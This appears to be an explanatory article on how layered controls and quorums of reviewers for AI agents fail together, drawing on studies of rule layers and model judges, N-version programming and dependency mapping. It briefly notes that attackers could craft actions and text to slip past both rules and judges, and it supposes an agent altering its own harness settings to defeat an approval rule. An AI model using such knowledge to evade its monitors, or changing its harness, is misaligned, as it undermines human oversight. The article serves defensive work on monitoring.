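Reliability engineers use the beta-factor model to estimate how much a shared cause weakens a group of similar controls. Let p be the probability that one control fails, and let β be the share of those failures that come from a cause that also disables the other control. Each control then fails for reasons of its own with probability (1 − β)p, and the shared cause strikes with probability βp. Two such controls both fail if each has its own failure or if the shared cause strikes, so the probability of joint failure is about

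((1 − β)p)² + βp.

The table shows the result when one failure in ten has a shared cause (β = 0.1).

| Failure probability of each control | Joint failure if independent | Joint failure with β = 0.1 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.018 | 1.8 times |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 11 times |
| 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 101 times |

The shared cause matters most when each control is strong. Weak controls often fail together by coincidence, but strong ones rarely do, so the term βp accounts for nearly all of their joint failure probability. At p = 0.001, adding a third control with the same shared cause would reduce joint failures by less than 1%, while halving β would almost halve them.

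The beta-factor model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause disables every control in the group. PTC's *Common Cause Failure Models*, a software manual, contrasts it with the alpha model, which gives separate probabilities for exactly two failures, exactly three and so on. The alpha model would suit a company where one policy bundle serves two of three controls. Both models need data on shared failures, which nuclear engineers can draw from records of past events. Operators of agents have little comparable experience, so for them β is mostly useful for testing how much an assumption about shared failures changes the result.

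### One rule layer and four model judges

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often controls on an agent's actions miss the same cases. The test used 1,119 proposed actions from three collections, with each action labelled allow, warn or block. Five controls gave a verdict on every action. One was a rule layer that compared the action's text with 174 patterns. The other four were language models acting as judges (GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus), which read the action and decided whether it should go ahead.

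The correct verdict for 560 of the actions was to block them. Yang counted a miss when a control allowed one of them or only warned about it.

| Pair | Misses by each control | Joint misses expected if independent | Joint misses observed | Effective layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer and Opus | 75 and 59 | 8 | 7 | 2.06 |
| Haiku and Opus | 59 and 59 | 6 | 29 | 1.32 |

The last column is Yang's effective number of layers,

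n = ln P / ln g,

where P is the joint miss rate and g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. The formula comes from asking how many independent layers, each missing at rate g, would produce the observed result. Together they would miss gⁿ of the cases, and setting gⁿ equal to P gives n.

For the rule layer and Opus, P is 7/560, or 1.25%, and g is 11.9%, so the count is −4.38 / −2.13 = 2.06. For Haiku and Opus, P is 5.18% and g is 10.5%, so the count is −2.96 / −2.25 = 1.32. Two independent controls have a count of 2. The count is lowest when the more accurate control misses only cases that the other also misses. This minimum is 1 if their miss rates are equal and slightly higher if they differ.

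The other pairs followed the same pattern. Any two judges together were worth 1.21 to 1.57 layers, and the rule layer with any one judge was worth 1.80 to 2.13. Using a judge from a different vendor added little independence. Yang tested a DeepSeek judge on two of the three collections, and its pairs with the other four judges were worth 1.31 to 1.43 layers.

Yang detected no link between the rule layer's misses and the judges' misses, but could not establish that they were independent. With so few joint misses, the 95% interval for the rule layer and Opus runs from 1.72 to 2.48. The difference between the two kinds of pair is clear only when all three collections are pooled, because the intervals overlap within each collection.

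#### Two ways to count escalations

Each control could also refer an action to a person, which the figures above count as a catch. Yang's stricter count treats a referral as a miss, because nobody has stopped the action at that point. GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions, far more than any other control, so its miss rate rises from 1.4% to 9.8% on the stricter count.

The main finding holds on both the strict and lenient counts. On the strict count, two judges were worth 1.22 to 1.44 layers, and the rule layer with a judge was worth 1.86 to 2.09. But the choice of count reversed five other conclusions, and each time the lenient count made GPT-5.5 look better. For example, GPT-5.5 appeared to catch 21 actions that the other three judges had all missed, but eight of those were referrals.

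The right count depends on what the human reviewer does with a referral. Developers approve most permission prompts without careful review, so an operator should probably plan with the strict count until it has measured how many harmful actions its own reviewers stop.

#### Why accuracy alone did not predict added value

Yang also counted the harmful actions that each control caught but a stack of three judges missed. The four judges can form four such stacks, and Yang added up the counts for all four, so the same action can count more than once.

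| Control added | Miss rate alone, strict count | Extra catches, lenient count | Extra catches, strict count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | 13.9% | 31 | 86 |
| Rule layer with extra rules for cloud systems | 11.1% | 31 | 86 |
| The fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 21 | 22 |
| A simple list of 50 forbidden patterns | 85.7% | 2 | 9 |

The extra cloud rules cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth but did not reduce the stack's misses, because the judges already caught every action those rules caught. The simple list was a very poor control by itself, but it caught a few actions that three judges had missed. The rule layer and the average judge had similar miss rates, but on the strict count the rule layer added almost four times as many catches as the average judge.

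A vendor's accuracy figure for a single control is therefore a poor guide to what a company would gain by adding that control. A better test is to run the new control on the same cases as the existing ones and count how many it catches that they missed.

#### Limits of the result

Nobody adapted the harmful actions to get past the controls. An attacker who knows the rules can look for an action that matches none of them and write text meant to sway the judge. A score near 2 on a fixed set of cases therefore does not show that the controls would stop someone who searches for cases that both miss.

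The rule layer also did much worse on unfamiliar actions. It missed about 6% of the harmful actions in two of the collections, but its developers had used those collections to tune or patch it. In the third, which covered subjects such as cloud identity and software supply chains, it missed 46 of 87 (52.9%). Even if two controls fail independently, one that misses half of all cases lets through about half of what the other misses.

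Yang built the rule layer, and all three collections came from the same project, so a further test on another team's collection of risky shell commands is useful. Every control missed most of those commands. On the strict count, pairs that included the rule layer scored only about halfway between complete overlap and independence, though they were still closer to independence than the pairs of judges.

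In 50 of the 112 batches that Yang sent to Opus for judging, the version that answered was not the one requested, and in 36 of those this was visible only in a field of the call record. The rule layer scored 1.83 with one version and 2.26 with the other. Operators who measure a stack should record which model answered each call and repeat the test when the model changes.

### Why separate work produces the same mistakes

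Software engineers had a similar hope for N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system takes the majority answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported the classic test of that hope. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random cases.

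Six of the programs never failed, and 23 gave the right answer in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, this would have happened in about 126 cases. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and the shared faults occurred in programs from both universities. Four programmers, for example, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is untrue when the computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson had carefully corrected the specification beforehand, so they attributed such faults to gaps in the programmers' understanding. They warned that the result came from one small program and showed only that N-version programming could be less reliable than the independence calculation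 predicts, not that it was useless.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages in 69 ways, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 initial tests. On a million cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, while about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Most of the faulty programs made the same geometrical mistake of using the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, which is sometimes different. Programs written in different languages by different agents often failed on exactly the same cases.

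Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, one very poor program accounted for 10,469 of the failures, and the other 47 averaged about 173. Much of the improvement came from outvoting that one program, so a company that already screens out poor controls should expect a smaller gain.

Shared mistakes do not require shared code or any contact between the authors. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses a model that Eckhardt and Lee published in 1985 to explain why. Some cases are hard for everyone. If b(x) and t(x) are the probabilities that two controls miss case x, and each control decides separately, the joint miss rate is

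E[b(x)t(x)] = E[b(x)] E[t(x)] + Cov(b(x), t(x)),

where E means the average over all cases. The covariance is positive when the cases that are hard for one control also tend to be hard for the other. Suppose two controls each miss 1% of easy cases and 19% of hard ones, and half of all cases are hard. Each misses 10% overall, but together they miss (0.01² + 0.19²) / 2, or 1.8%, instead of 1%.

This is the same joint failure rate as in the first row of the beta-factor table, although nothing has broken. A joint miss rate can therefore show that two controls overlap without showing why. In Yang's study, hard cases explained 32% to 62% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on how Yang measured difficulty and counted escalations. Yang could not determine from the data what caused the rest.

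Ghanem also proposes a test for setups where one model writes code and another reviews it. The tester divides the reviewer's miss rate on flaws the writer introduced by its miss rate on flaws from an unrelated source. A ratio of one suggests independence, and a higher ratio suggests that the reviewer shares the writer's blind spots.

### Reviewers that share evidence

Controls may also agree on a wrong answer because they received the same wrong information. Some companies require a risky change to be approved by a quorum, which is a group of agents large enough to authorize it. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) counts how many separate faults could reach enough agents to get a harmful action approved.

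Suppose deleting a database copy requires approval from three of five reviewers, and three of the five check whether anyone is using the copy by reading the same monitoring feed. One stale reading could produce all three approvals, so the minimum number of faults that could get the deletion wrongly approved is one. More generally, if an action needs m approvals and no single fault can affect more than r reviewers, this minimum is between m/r (rounded up) and m.

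Adding reviewers without requiring more approvals cannot increase this count, because the original reviewers can still approve the action by themselves. The company has to require more approvals or give the reviewers separate sources of evidence. For the database, one reviewer could read the monitoring feed, another the network traffic and a third the database's own record of open transactions.

He and Yu simulated groups of three reviewers and introduced a fault into the evidence. The table shows how often each group approved an unsafe action.

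| Group | Two of three must approve | All three must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, shared evidence | 97.3% | 74.4% |
| Different models, shared evidence | 96.8% | 72.7% |
| Same model, separate evidence | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| Different models, separate evidence | 6.7% | 0.1% |

These figures illustrate the mechanism but are weak evidence about real agents, because He and Yu programmed the reviewers' error rates. Their simulation left out faults shared by copies of one model, so it could not show any benefit from using different models. He and Yu have written 120 tasks for testing the idea on real models but report no results from them.

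An experiment with real models suggests that the choice of model does matter. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports 18,000 trials in which one agent handed work to another and fixed code scored the results. When both agents used the same model, both failed in 90% of the trials in which at least one did. Using a different model for the second agent weakened the link between their failures. Taking that model from another vendor gave no significant further improvement, which fits Yang's result with DeepSeek. An earlier paper, *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026), treats a difference in provider or prompt as a hypothesis about independence that still needs evidence.

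Reviewers can also lose their independence by talking to one another. *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums* (2026) gives an example with five agents that each have a 30% chance of wrongly approving an action. If they vote separately and approval must be unanimous, they wrongly approve the action 0.24% of the time. If they first average their opinions, they all vote with the initial majority and wrongly approve it 16.3% of the time. A unanimous vote then shows only that at least three of the five agreed at the start, so a company should record each reviewer's vote before any discussion.

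### What these tests cannot find

Yang, Knight and Leveson, and Ron and colleagues all measured shared blind spots, in which controls run normally but miss the same cases. He and Yu's quorums add the case where reviewers receive the same bad evidence. A stolen key or a wrong policy bundle is a different cause of failure, since it can defeat controls that share no blind spots. Yang's rule layer and judge would still score about 2 if both took their settings from one gateway, because nobody tampers with the gateway during the test. Such a test would not have predicted the cloud outages or the key thefts either.

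Testing also cannot confirm very low rates of joint failure. If n harmful cases produce no joint miss, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 harmful cases, and Yang had 560. Butler and Finelli of NASA similarly found, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that at the highest levels of reliability, no experiment can justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

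Operators therefore need to look for shared causes directly, first on paper with a dependency map and then by causing faults on purpose.

### Drawing a dependency map

A dependency map shows which controls each possible fault would defeat. An operator can draw one as follows:

1. Choose one harmful outcome, such as the agent sending the company's code to a stranger, and list every control that should prevent it.
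2. For each control, list what it needs in order to work. This includes its rules, keys, login service, software, host machine and sources of evidence, and the people who can change any of them.
3. Trace each item back to its source. Two data services count as separate only if they do not read from the same database, and two policy bundles only if one program does not generate both.
4. For each source, mark the controls that would fail if it were wrong, stolen or unavailable. These can differ, since a control that fails closed survives a missing bundle but not a wrong one.
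5. Find the smallest number of faults that would together defeat every control on the list.

The last step uses He and Yu's count. If any control in a stack can block an action, the stack works like a quorum that needs every vote, so a set of faults has to affect all the controls to let through an action that should be blocked.

Comparing controls for similarities can reveal dependencies that a list of connections would miss. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) groups components that are likely to fail from the same cause, often because they share a purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. For an agent's controls, the equivalents include a shared software library, team of administrators or update schedule. If both controls are language models, Ghanem would also compare their training data, base model, training methods, prompts and tools. If the operator can't tell whether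 two controls share something, He and Yu's rule is to assume that they do.

The next table applies the method to the assistant that reads email and edits code. Its tool filter, network filter and approval rule all load the same policy bundle.

| Fault | Tool filter | Network filter | Approval rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule in the shared bundle is too loose | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| A thief uses the bundle-signing key | Fails | Fails | Fails |
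| A thief uses an administrator's login to the policy store | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| An intruder controls the gateway | Fails | Works | Works |
| An intruder controls the sandbox's network settings | Works | Fails | Works |
| The agent can change the harness's settings | Works | Works | Fails |

A single fault in the shared bundle, the signing key or the administrator's login is enough to defeat all three controls. If each control had its own bundle, an attacker would still need only one fault, in either the signing key or the login. The number of faults needed rises only when the company has dealt with all three shared dependencies. If no other shared fault exists, an attacker would then need three separate faults.

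The count doesn't measure how likely each fault is. A single key in well-guarded hardware may be safer than two passwords in readable files, even though its count is lower. The count also depends on the map being complete. Discovering another shared dependency can lower the count but never raise it, so operators should treat it as an upper bound.

### Testing the map with deliberate faults

A fault test checks whether the controls behave as the map predicts. It needs a copy of the system with its own keys and no real data, because some tests deliberately make controls fail.

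1. Prepare harmless test actions, some that the rules should allow and some that they should refuse, such as sending a dummy file to an unapproved address that the company owns.
2. Send every action to each control separately and record the answers. In a working stack, the first control that refuses an action hides what the later ones would have done.
3. Introduce one fault from the map, for example by cutting off the bundle server, loading a rule that is too loose, stopping the login service or giving a reviewer a stale reading.
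4. Send the actions again. Record whether each control refused, allowed or gave no answer, and whether anyone received an alert.
5. Keep the fault in place until saved rules and access tokens have expired, then repeat the actions.
6. Remove the fault, and check that every control returns to the current rules.

To simulate a stolen signing key, the operator can sign an unapproved bundle with the copy's own key and see which controls accept it, then withdraw the key and time how long the controls take to reject it. Where controls are language models that share prompts or tools, Ghanem suggests auditing their configuration and planting injection canaries, harmless instructions that show whether a model obeys text it should only read.

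If a control fails when it should work according to the map, it has a dependency that nobody listed. If it keeps working when it should fail, it may be more independent than expected, or it may be using a saved copy that has not yet expired, which is why the fifth step matters. In either case, the operator should correct the map, then repeat the tests after any change to keys, bundles or administrators' accounts.

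An operator can combine the two kinds of evidence in a rough estimate. Let P be the joint miss rate when the controls are working, and let q be the share of harmful actions that arrive while a shared fault has disabled them all. The overall joint miss rate is then

q + (1 − q)P.

A fault that is active for 1% of harmful actions (q = 1%) nearly doubles the miss rate for the rule layer and Opus, from Yang's 1.25% to about 2.2%.

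For accidents, q may be small, because a faulty bundle may last only a few hours. That estimate is a poor guide to theft, because someone who steals a key will act while the key still works. For that attacker, q is close to one, however well the controls scored on test cases. Protection against theft depends on how many separate things the attacker has to steal and how quickly the company can cancel them.
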